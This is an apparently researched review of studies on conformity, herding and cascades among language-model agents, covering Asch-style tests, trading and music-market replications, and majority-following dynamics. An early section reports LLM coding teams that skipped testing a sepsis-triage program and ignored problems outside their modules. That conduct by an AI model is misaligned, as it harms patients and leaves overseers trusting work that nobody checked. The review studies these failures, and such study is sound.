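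Later results differ by environment. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents in a larger and more open world did about equally well whether or not they could see an expert, even with an added training task of the kind Ndousse and colleagues used, possibly because agents were often out of each other's sight. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) reports more success in a simulated search for rewards. Its agents used simple cues from an expert's behaviour, without inferring what the expert believed or wanted, and learned enough about how their environment worked to cope with new conditions.

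### Teams that check less than one agent would

LLM agents that work together can also leave checking to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same jobs. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In the team version, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. All nine ran the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five versions of Anthropic's Claude.

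The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose which goal to put first. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught among 100 new patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams' programs scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 or less for the other two models.

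To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another language model read the record of each run and note whether any agent had run the whole program on real patient data, whether any had seen it miss sepsis cases, and whether any had then tried to fix it. Teams generally did all three less often. This is striking because only one of a team's nine agents had to do each. Even if each agent had only a 20% chance of testing the program, independently of the others, 87% of runs would have included a test.

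Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so they statistically account for 84% of it. The researchers did not assign who tested the program, so this doesn't prove that the missing tests caused the gap. On a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was about 12 points. The same behaviours accounted for only 16% of it, too little to distinguish from chance.

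The agents shared a goal and had nothing obvious to gain by leaving the test to someone else, though the result resembles free-riding. They tended to keep to their assigned module, even after noticing a problem elsewhere. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program restored much of the testing. The study recorded what agents did and said, so it cannot show whether the coders took their colleagues' silence as a sign that the program worked.

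Anyone else who treats that silence as evidence should consider how often agents on the team investigate. The probability that an LLM agent has investigated (k in the purchasing example) can depend on whether it is working alone. An observer who estimated k from a model's solo work could therefore give far too much weight to the fact that nine copies of that model finished a program without objecting.

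## How language models weigh others' answers against their own evidence

An agent's agreement with other agents is some evidence that they are right. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the agent saw their answers first and, if so, how heavily it relied on them. Researchers have measured this reliance in language models with two experimental designs first used on people.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) summarises an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch introduced in 1951. One real participant sat in a row with seven confederates and answered questions whose answers were plain to see. On the critical trials, all seven confederates gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them on about a third of these trials, and a majority of three was enough for the full effect. Deutsch and Gerard's line-matching experiment used a version of this design.

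On harder questions, the Asch design does not define a correct amount of conformity. Suppose a model gets 70% of two-option questions right and assumes that its seven peers are equally accurate and answered independently. If all seven disagree with it, the odds are about 161 to 1 that they are right, so the model should adopt their answer. Doing so counts as a mistake in the experiment only because the experimenter chose wrong answers for the peers. A low conformity rate could therefore reflect either good judgement or a tendency to ignore peers even when they are probably right.

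The cascade design, which follows Anderson and Holt's marble game, avoids this problem. The prompt gives the accuracy of each signal, so Bayes' rule determines how much each one should count.

### Tests that state how accurate everyone is

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) applied the cascade design to nine models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 3.1. Newer models may behave differently.

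In the medical task, a model chose between two equally likely diagnoses. It saw one symptom, which pointed to the right diagnosis 66.7% of the time, and the opinions of one to three other clinicians, who were each right 66.7% of the time. A legal task had the same structure with an accuracy of 55%, and an investment task used 70%. The researchers then estimated two weights, a for the model's own signal and b for the others' answers:

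final odds = (own likelihood ratio)^a × (others' combined likelihood ratio)^b

Under correct reasoning, both weights equal 1. The last two columns of the table show how accurate each source would have to be to justify its estimated weight.

| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on own signal | Weight on others | Own signal treated as | Each other answer treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54% accurate | 58% accurate |
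| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 60% accurate | 61% accurate |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67% accurate | 65% accurate |

The models gave too little weight to all signals when the signals were fairly reliable, but too much weight to other people's answers when signals were barely better than a coin toss. A weight of 1.55 on a 55% signal causes an error of only a few percentage points because the signal is so weak. In the legal task, the models reported 68% confidence on average when the evidence justified 65%.

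The same pattern appeared when a model's own signal and the others' answers cancelled out, making both choices equally good. Models followed their own signal 61% of the time in the investment task, 54% in the medical task and 40% in the legal task.

*Disentangling the Drivers* attributes the legal result to something like normative influence, which takes over when uncertainty is high. The experiment can't establish this, because each level of accuracy came with its own story. The models may have doubted the prompt's claim that experienced lawyers are right only 55% of the time. They also had no group to please, and they gave the same weight to human and AI advisers. The design also doesn't test whether models notice advisers copying each other, since the correct weights treat every adviser's answer as independent.

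### A trading experiment

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, repeats a trading experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. It uses four language models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

Traders take turns buying or selling an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and everyone can see the earlier trades and the current price. In the first version, the price is updated by Bayes' rule after every trade. Because the price already includes what the earlier trades revealed, traders do best by always following their own signal. The models bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals.

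In the second version, the market maker, who sets the price, thinks there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to the asset. The price therefore moves too little, and after several purchases it can be profitable to buy even with a bad signal. The professionals followed their signals in 51% of decisions and the models in 97%. Herding, which means ignoring the signal and following the crowd, would have paid better in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never did it. In a third version, where the price never moved, the models followed their signals more than 99% of the time, although herding would have paid in about a third of decisions.

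Hansen and Lee (2026) later gave an example of a missed opportunity. Four traders had bought, one had sold and one had not traded, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 given a good signal and 30 given a bad one, so it chose to buy in the first case and sell in the second. Those values are right for a trader who has seen only the signal. Given the earlier trades as well, the asset was worth 96 on average after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so buying was better either way. After a bad signal, selling would have lost 21 on average, while buying would have gained 21.

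In nearly two thirds of the written explanations, the model calculated the asset's value from the signal alone, and in at most about a quarter it took the earlier trades into account. Ignoring the earlier trades also made some models trade against the crowd in the first version. At a price of 15.52, for example, one bought on a bad signal because it still valued the asset at 30.

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI traders herd less than people do and so might cause fewer price bubbles. But the professionals rarely herded either. In the second version, they followed the crowd regardless of their signals in about 6% of decisions, although doing so would have been profitable in about 40%. Much of the gap between 51% and 97% comes from people choosing not to trade. The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its signal in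 98% of decisions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 71%, and Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in fewer than 40%.

The models could herd if the prompt stated when herding would be profitable. With this information, in the second version, they followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, though doing so would have been profitable in 82%, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Without this information, they had been poor at noticing that others' trades were useful evidence, but their choices, like those of the stubborn players in the marble game, were more useful to anyone watching.

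### Whether these tests measure more than arithmetic

These tests may measure arithmetic more than social judgement, because their prompts give the model most of what an observer normally has to work out. In the purchasing example, the hard part was estimating whether the other agent had investigated the supplier, how good its judgement was, and why else it might decline. Here, a stated accuracy of 66.7% replaces all three estimates, so the model only has to multiply.

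There is evidence that the way a prompt presents numbers affects how much weight models give them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine models the results of earlier coin tosses and measured how many new tosses it took to match their influence. For a correct reasoner, 64 old tosses count as much as 64 new ones. The models counted them as 20 to 53 new tosses when the prompt listed every toss, and as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a reasoning step first included the totals, the old tosses counted as 58 to 67 new ones in either format.

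The weight a model gives to others' answers, when measured with one form of prompt, may not apply to another. For example, a model might respond differently to forty separate answers than to a line stating that forty agents chose the same package, even though the evidence is the same.

In the trading experiment, though, the models correctly calculated what the signal implied but didn't account for the other traders, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain the results. Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which red meant good news and green meant bad, which doesn't change the calculation. In that version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before.

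A queueing experiment by Kremer and Debo comes closer to testing social judgement, because participants have to work out for themselves what other people's behaviour implies. Four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product that may be good or worthless, and each purchase lengthens the wait for the next customer. In one condition nobody knows the quality, while in the second each customer has a 50% chance of knowing it. In the second condition, a long wait suggests that informed customers bought the product, and a short wait suggests that they didn't. In the human experiments, customers who didn't know the quality drew both conclusions.

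*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) ran this experiment with 11 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. None reproduced both effects.

Some small models often chose badly even as informed customers, who knew the quality and only had to compare two payoffs. The smallest Llama model made the more profitable choice just 39% of the time, and two others did so about 70% of the time. With informed choices this unreliable, even a perfect reasoner further back in the queue would have learned little from the wait.

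Larger models produced more reliable customers but misread the queue. When some of the other customers might know the quality, the share of uninformed customers who bought at a three-week wait rose from 1% to 51% for Qwen2.5-32B and from under 1% to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. But both models bought almost every time at the shortest wait, so they didn't treat an empty queue as a sign of low quality. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake of treating longer waits only as a drawback, not as a sign of high quality, although its purchases at the shortest wait fell from 100% to 12% when informed customers might be present.

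These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But the experiment identifies two separate abilities that a test with stated accuracies assumes. Agents must be able to act on what they know, and observers must be able to work out what an agent's action or inaction reveals.

### How models respond to unanimous wrong peers

Most recent studies of conformity in language models use the Asch design. The model typically answers a question alone, sees several peers give the same wrong answer, then answers again. The experimenter normally writes the peers' answers. Most of these studies use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

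There is no single rate at which language models conform to their peers' answers, because results vary widely between models and the studies differ in their questions, prompts and number of peers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks with seven wrong peers. The models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time, well below the 32% that the paper gives for Asch's participants. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used three peers and questions that the models had already answered correctly. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of them, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%.

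Language models' conformity may depend little on the presence of peers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small models answer a question, read the line "The answer is B" six times with no indication of who had written it, and answer again. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to check their work.

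The share of correct answers that the models changed fell to 57.4% when the six lines were attributed to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, and rose to 79.4% when they were attributed to a panel of expert professors. It was 67.7% even when the lines supposedly came from a corrupted log. It fell to 15.2% when the lines named an option that didn't exist, so the effect depended largely on the lines naming a real option.

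Hu and Qu also compared repeating one line with showing the same number of lines from different named speakers. The repeated line was sometimes more persuasive, so a single unattributed claim could gain influence just by appearing several times. This is worse than the naive inference Eyster and Rabin describe, in which each choice at least comes from a different agent.

Several other things affect how often models give in:

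- **Plausibility.** *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but mostly towards answers close to their own. They hardly moved towards distant ones.
- **Confidence.** In Hu and Qu's experiment, the share of correct answers that models gave up rose from 66.5% to 77.3% on questions where they had been less than 90% confident.
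- **Size.** Larger models are not reliably more resistant. The smallest model that Soffer and colleagues report on individually, with 3 billion parameters, conformed far more than the rest. But in Hu and Qu's experiment, larger models in the Qwen family gave in more often than smaller ones, and Ni and Zou's two Qwen models show the same pattern.
- **Number of peers.** More peers don't always have more influence. Ten were often no more persuasive than five in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity*, and Gemma gave in to three peers more often than to five in Ni and Zou's experiment.
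- **Reasoning.** Asking models to reason before answering halved conformity in the study by Soffer and colleagues, from 13.3% to 6.7%.

An ally who gives the right answer makes less difference to models than to people. Soffer and colleagues note that a single ally cut conformity among Asch's participants from about 32% to 5.5%. In their own experiment, where labels on the peers also affected the results, an ally with the same label as the majority barely changed the models' conformity.

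### Whether wrong peers mislead more than right peers correct

Following its peers can make a model more or less accurate, depending on how often they are right. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both effects with four open-weight models, 2,500 questions and six simulated peers. When the peers all gave the same wrong answer, the share of correct answers that models abandoned rose by 47 percentage points. When the peers all gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose by only 19 points.

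Both increases are measured against a condition with mixed peers, and that choice of baseline explains much of the difference. There, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer was the most common. The baseline therefore already helped models correct mistakes and keep correct answers.

Hu and Qu used the same pool of questions but compared the results with those from simply asking the model again. With this baseline, the two effects were almost equal.

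| Study and condition | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, mixed peers | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| Qu and colleagues, unanimous peers | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| Hu and Qu, asked again | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Hu and Qu, repeated answer with no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |

The effect of the baseline is especially clear for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models. It went along with its peers almost every time, giving up 95.5% of its correct answers when they were all wrong and correcting 98.2% of its mistakes when they were all right. But it also corrected 55.6% of its mistakes in the baseline condition, where the peers were mixed, so by the study's measure right peers helped it much less than wrong peers harmed it.

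Models may still be somewhat more likely to give up a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. In the unanimous conditions, they gave up 62.9% of their correct answers and corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones. Qu and colleagues point out, however, that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder. The models' peers also gave no reasons, and reasons might have helped a model recognise a right answer.

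Qu and colleagues also found that when models started with a wrong answer and all the peers agreed on a different wrong answer, the models switched to the peers' answer 57% of the time. This matters for counting votes because errors that had been spread over several options, and would have partly cancelled out, became concentrated on one.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't help the models tell good advice from bad. When Qu and colleagues asked for it, the share of correct answers that models abandoned in response to wrong peers fell from 64% to 37%, but the models also accepted fewer corrections. Asking them to reconsider at the end had a similar effect. The share of correct answers they abandoned fell to 41%, and the share of mistakes they corrected fell from 53% to 33%. Both prompts mostly made the models less willing to change their answers, which would have looked like an improvement in an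 experiment that included only wrong peers.

### When the stated answer differs from what the model represents

A model that changes its answer may still contain the information behind its original one. Ni and Zou tested this with questions that have an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, a model must first identify Spain, then recall that its capital is Madrid. The peers all answered Rome, and neither they nor the question mentioned Spain. If a model that switched to Rome still represents Spain internally, it has kept part of its original reasoning.

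To look for the middle step, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity inside a model into the words it is closest to producing. They applied it just as the model began its second answer and checked whether the original middle step was among the top 100 candidates. When Qwen3.5-4B gave in, the original step appeared there 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated place or institution did. The difference was 24 points for Gemma, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and only 3 for Llama.

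The models' own earlier answer was still in the prompt, and they could have recovered Spain from it. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, the signal remained in all four models and rose to 25 points in Llama. The models could therefore work out the middle step from the question and still state an answer that didn't follow from that step.

Strengthening the internal signal for the original middle step restored the original answer 41% of the time in the smaller of the two Qwen models and 19% in the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated signal. This suggests that the Qwen models could still use the information they had retained. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

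Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent Spain without believing that the answer is Madrid. When copies of a model debated freely, the most common stated answer after the first round was at least as accurate as the answer indicated by the lens, in all four models. The study's narrower result is that agents who state the same answer may not have reached it in the same way, or in any way that supports it.

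*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) looked for a similar gap in what agents say to one another. It studied pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others accept it. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy such as a ban on petrol leaf blowers. The prompts gave 16 of them a private belief against the policy and the other four a belief in favour. Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of the opponents failed to oppose the policy in public.

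This was partly a result of following the prompts, which told opponents that others seemed to support the policy and gave them the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in". Without those two instructions, the rates were still 52% to 92%, and YS concludes that conformity arises from the interaction itself. But the shorter prompts apparently still described who had endorsed the policy, in terms designed to put social pressure on dissenters, and they still labelled the agent's belief as private. An agent could reasonably take both as instructions to be discreet.

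The scoring also affects the figures. A program searched each statement for words such as "concerns" or "makes sense" and counted neutral statements as conforming, so an agent that took no position on the policy counted the same as one that praised it. And because the prompts supplied the private beliefs, the study shows how models play people with hidden opinions, but not that models hide opinions of their own.

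But the reason for the silence may not matter to an observer. After the discussions, YS asked opponents in three of the models to estimate how much of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimate was 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. The prompts may have contributed to these errors by describing the others as supportive, but the discussions evidently didn't correct them.

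### What an answer is worth after the model has seen others'

The measured rates can be turned into likelihood ratios. Suppose a model working alone correctly answers 70% of questions that have two possible answers. If it agrees with its colleagues without having seen their answer, its agreement supports that answer with a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3.

Now suppose the model is shown the colleagues' unanimous answer first and switches its answer as often as the models in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* did. If the colleagues are right, the model agrees with them about 85% of the time, because 70% of its answers already matched theirs and it switches about half of the rest. If they are wrong, it still agrees about 74% of the time, because 30% already matched and it switches 63% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.15, so the model's agreement adds almost no evidence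 to the colleagues' answer.

Disagreement remains much more informative. The model holds out against its colleagues in 26% of cases where they are wrong and 15% of cases where they are right, so its dissent favours their being wrong by a ratio of about 1.8. A system that goes with the majority discards this dissent, which is the most useful answer such a model can give.

These ratios can change greatly with a detail of the prompt. In Ni and Zou's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to wrong peers on 8% of the questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when they replaced that answer with the words "answer submitted". If the model always agrees with peers who are right, its agreement on such questions is evidence that the peers are right, with a likelihood ratio of about 12 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. An observer who reads only the final answer can't tell which ratio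 applies.

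## What happens when many language-model agents watch one another

In most of the conformity experiments described so far, the researchers wrote the peers' answers. In a working system, the peers are also responding to other agents, and each agent's choice becomes part of what the next one sees. This feedback can turn a mild influence on each agent into a strong one on the group. Suppose 60 out of 100 agents have chosen option A, and an agent that sees this split chooses A 69% of the time. If agents reconsider one at a time, A's share drifts up towards 69%. An agent that sees 69% might then choose A 82% of the time, so the share keeps rising until it settles at about 98%.

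### The Music Lab experiment

Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the classic test of this feedback in people, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built an online music market, Music Lab, which drew 14,341 participants. Everyone saw the same 48 songs by unknown bands, chose which to play, rated those songs and could then download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight separate copies of the market, or worlds, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

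The choices of people who saw no counts show how appealing each song was by itself. Popularity in the eight worlds depended on more than appeal, because the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. In every world, popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who saw no counts. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. Appeal still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

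### The same experiment with 13 language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models. They generated 48 new songs, to reduce the risk that a model had been trained on them, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a short persona that included an age, a country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles from the list, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

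For each of the 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw the counts beside titles listed in random order. In another eight, they saw the counts beside titles ranked by count. All the agents in a world ran the same model.

The study's two main measures are divergence and unpredictability. Divergence compares each song's share of the recommendations in a world with its share among agents that saw no counts. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of these shares, with more weight given to songs that had larger shares in that world. If the counts changed nothing, divergence would be zero. Unpredictability compares the worlds with one another. If a song gets 10% of the recommendations in one world and 4% in another, the gap is six percentage points, and unpredictability is the average gap over all pairs of worlds and all songs.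 If agents in every world converged on the same song, and few agents recommended it without seeing counts, divergence would be high and unpredictability low.

When agents saw the counts, the models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab. When the counts also set the order of the list, it was about four times the human figure. These multiples can overstate the difference, because divergence grows faster than the shift in choices. If two songs each get half the recommendations when nobody sees counts, and showing counts moves the split to 60–40, the divergence is 0.02. A move to 80–20 is three times as large a shift, but the divergence is 0.19, nearly ten times as large.

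Even without counts, the models also concentrated on a few songs much more than people did, which left more songs with a tiny share. If one of those songs becomes popular in one world, its ratio is huge, so the models' narrower choices may explain some of the gap in divergence.

The gap between models and people is smaller when measured by unpredictability, which doesn't depend on ratios. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were on average only modestly more unpredictable than people, while the other models were more than twice as unpredictable. With counts alone, all 13 models were less predictable than people, but with ranking, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable.

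More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general index of ability and its divergence was −0.85 with ranking and −0.55 with counts alone, the latter just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Most of the high scorers were also reasoning models, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026, and Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one to fall as models improve.

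They also checked how well the first 30 agents' recommendations in each world predicted those of later agents. The table compares this with how well the songs' appeal, measured without counts, predicted their popularity. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Population | Counts shown: appeal | Counts shown: first 30 | Ranked by count: appeal | Ranked by count: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
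| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

For Gemma 3 4B with ranking, the first 30 agents' picks predicted almost all of the final popularity, and appeal predicted almost none of it. This suggests copying. If the agents had simply shared the same tastes, the early picks would have predicted the later ones even if no agent had seen any counts, but appeal would have predicted popularity just as well. Someone who looked at the final counts in such a world would see the recommendations of 720 agents and learn little more than what the first 30 had picked.

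### Whether the group corrects itself

A bad start does less harm if later choices move back towards the songs' real appeal. To test whether they did, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely each half matched the ranking without counts. In the human data, the later half matched better in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when people saw counts and from 0.58 to 0.66 when the counts also set the order. Among the models, some worlds moved towards the songs' appeal and others away from it, and the average change was close to zero when the counts also set the order. A longer run might still have corrected these worlds.

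People can recover even from popularity counts that start out false. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the songs' popularity counts in a music market with 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the most appealing songs eventually regained their popularity.

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as only a rough benchmark. No human group did the models' version of the task. People heard the music and played as many songs as they liked, while the models read lyrics and each agent had to pick exactly four. When the researchers raised this to 12, the models herded less, though the main patterns remained. The human figures may also overstate herding in the ranked worlds, because people tend to pick from the top of any list, which most of the models hardly did.

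There was also no correct answer. An agent deciding what to recommend to others has some reason to consider what others have recommended, so following the counts isn't necessarily a mistake. But it makes the counts much less useful for learning which songs the agents would have liked.

Every world that showed counts showed live counts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback on divergence from the effect of seeing any popularity figures at all. Unpredictability is clearer evidence of feedback. The worlds began identical and could only end up so far apart because the counts carried forward chance differences in early choices.

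### Following the majority when there is nothing to know

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) ran a simpler experiment in which agents could base their choices only on what other agents chose. Their paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, was published in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. They gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary options, which were random letters according to *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026). One agent at a time then saw a list of what all the others currently supported and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and their prompts didn't ask them to agree.

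Let m be the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. For nearly every model, this formula fits the probability that an agent chooses A:

P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. The example at the start of this section uses β = 2. If β were 0.8, an agent that saw 60% support for A would choose A only 58% of the time, and the majority would shrink instead of growing. The dividing line between shrinking and growing is β = 1, although a large group needs a considerably higher value to reach complete agreement.

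In experiments with models that are all now old, groups of 50 agents reached complete agreement in all 20 runs with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, but never with Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo. For most models, agents followed the majority less strongly as the group grew. The researchers estimate that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In groups of 1,000, the largest tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still followed the majority much more strongly than agreement requires.

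An agent that treated each choice as a separate piece of evidence would respond more strongly to the same percentage majority in a larger group. A 60% majority is a lead of two among ten agents but 200 among 1,000, which would be overwhelming evidence if the choices were independent. A weaker response to the larger group therefore doesn't look like adding up evidence. But no letter was correct, so agreement among a thousand agents shows only which letter happened to get ahead.

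The more capable models followed the majority more in this experiment but less in the song experiment. This may be because capable models make better use of whatever the prompt contains. The list of other agents' letters showed only what the majority chose, while the song experiment also included lyrics. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two used mostly different models.

### When the majority opposes the agents' own preference

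Most choices are not between random letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used the same procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. They added a term h for the agent's own leaning, so that βm in the formula becomes β(m + h). Written as odds, the new formula is:

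odds of choosing A = e^(2βh) × e^(2βm)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the agent's leaning in place of the prior odds and the majority in place of the likelihood ratio.

A group can then get stuck on the option its members like less. Suppose β is 2 and the agents lean towards A enough that each would choose it 69% of the time in an evenly split group. A group that starts evenly split settles on A. But if only 5% of agents start on A, each agent chooses A about 6% of the time, and the group stays mostly on the other option. It would move to A only if the agents leaned towards A strongly enough to choose it about 75% of the time in an evenly split group.

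The simulations behaved much as the formula predicts. Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" from an even start. When 90% of the agents started on "biological sex classification", virtually every run ended there. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the group moved to renewable energy from any starting point. The researchers estimated that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. When they added 35 agents that never changed their minds and later removed them, the other 50 stayed on the side they had been pushed to.

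De Marzo and colleagues use "collective misalignment" for any case in which a group settles against the option it would have reached if opinions had started evenly split. The term therefore applies to choosing between cats and dogs as well as to public policy, and the outcome need not be false or harmful. The experimental conditions also favoured following the majority. The prompt included neither facts about the issue nor the agent's previous opinion, and the researchers turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in models that offered it.

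### Predicting a cascade from one agent's responses

On a social network, an agent sees only what the accounts it follows have done. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents running a small Mistral model. A few agents started by sharing a political post. Each time more of an agent's contacts shared the post, the agent decided whether to share it too.

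Before predicting what a network would do, the researchers measured how a single agent responds. They told it how many of the accounts it followed supported a post, asked 200 times whether it would share the post, and repeated this for many combinations of supporters and contacts, which took about two million queries per post. Both the number and the proportion of contacts who supported the post mattered. An agent shared the post at most 1% of the time when two of its ten contacts supported it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts did.

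An agent that declines gets another chance each time one more contact shares. If it shares with probability f1 after seeing one sharer, f2 after seeing two, and so on, the probability that it has shared by the time n contacts have is:

1 − (1 − f1) × (1 − f2) × … × (1 − fn)

If the chance of copying is 10% at each of five independent steps, the chance of at least one copy is about 41%. A post can therefore spread far even if the rate of copying in any one decision is low.

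Baumann and Starnini could usually predict from these measurements how far a post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed to take off. They point out that this is expected, because their agents had no memory and responded only to the post and the two numbers in the prompt. The more useful finding is that simpler measurements gave wrong predictions: a response averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts, and one measured in a single large group, as in the experiments with letters and opinions.

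When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about gun rights, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts. On a network where most agents had few contacts, this was enough for the post to spread from 1.6% of agents to about 73%. The averaged response did not predict this spread at all. These figures come from one small model, one prompt and four posts, so they may not carry over to other agents. But they show why a share count is hard to interpret without knowing who saw what, since the same post can stall on one network and reach most of another.

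### Near-total agreement that may not be a cascade

All the experiments described so far in this section included a comparison, such as agents that saw no counts or groups with different starting points. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a position paper by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), bases its conclusion about cascades largely on how often agents agreed. Four agents running the same model assessed 5,760 invented loan applications in turn. They had different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, and each saw the decisions and reasons of those before it. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and later agents corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. With a small model, they agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Bajaj and colleagues interpret the near-total agreement as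 a cascade in which the first decision passes unchanged from agent to agent.

The four agents in the chain might have agreed even without seeing one another's decisions, because they read the same application, with the same credit score and income, and ran the same model. If such agents agree 99.9% of the time when they decide separately, agreement in a chain has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is almost no evidence of copying. The lack of corrections has the same problem, because an application that misleads the first agent may also mislead the other three even if they never see its decision. The researchers also had four agents decide separately and passed their decisions to a judge, but the paper doesn't report how often those four agreed. Without that rate, we can't tell whether seeing earlier decisions made the agents in the chain more likely to agree.

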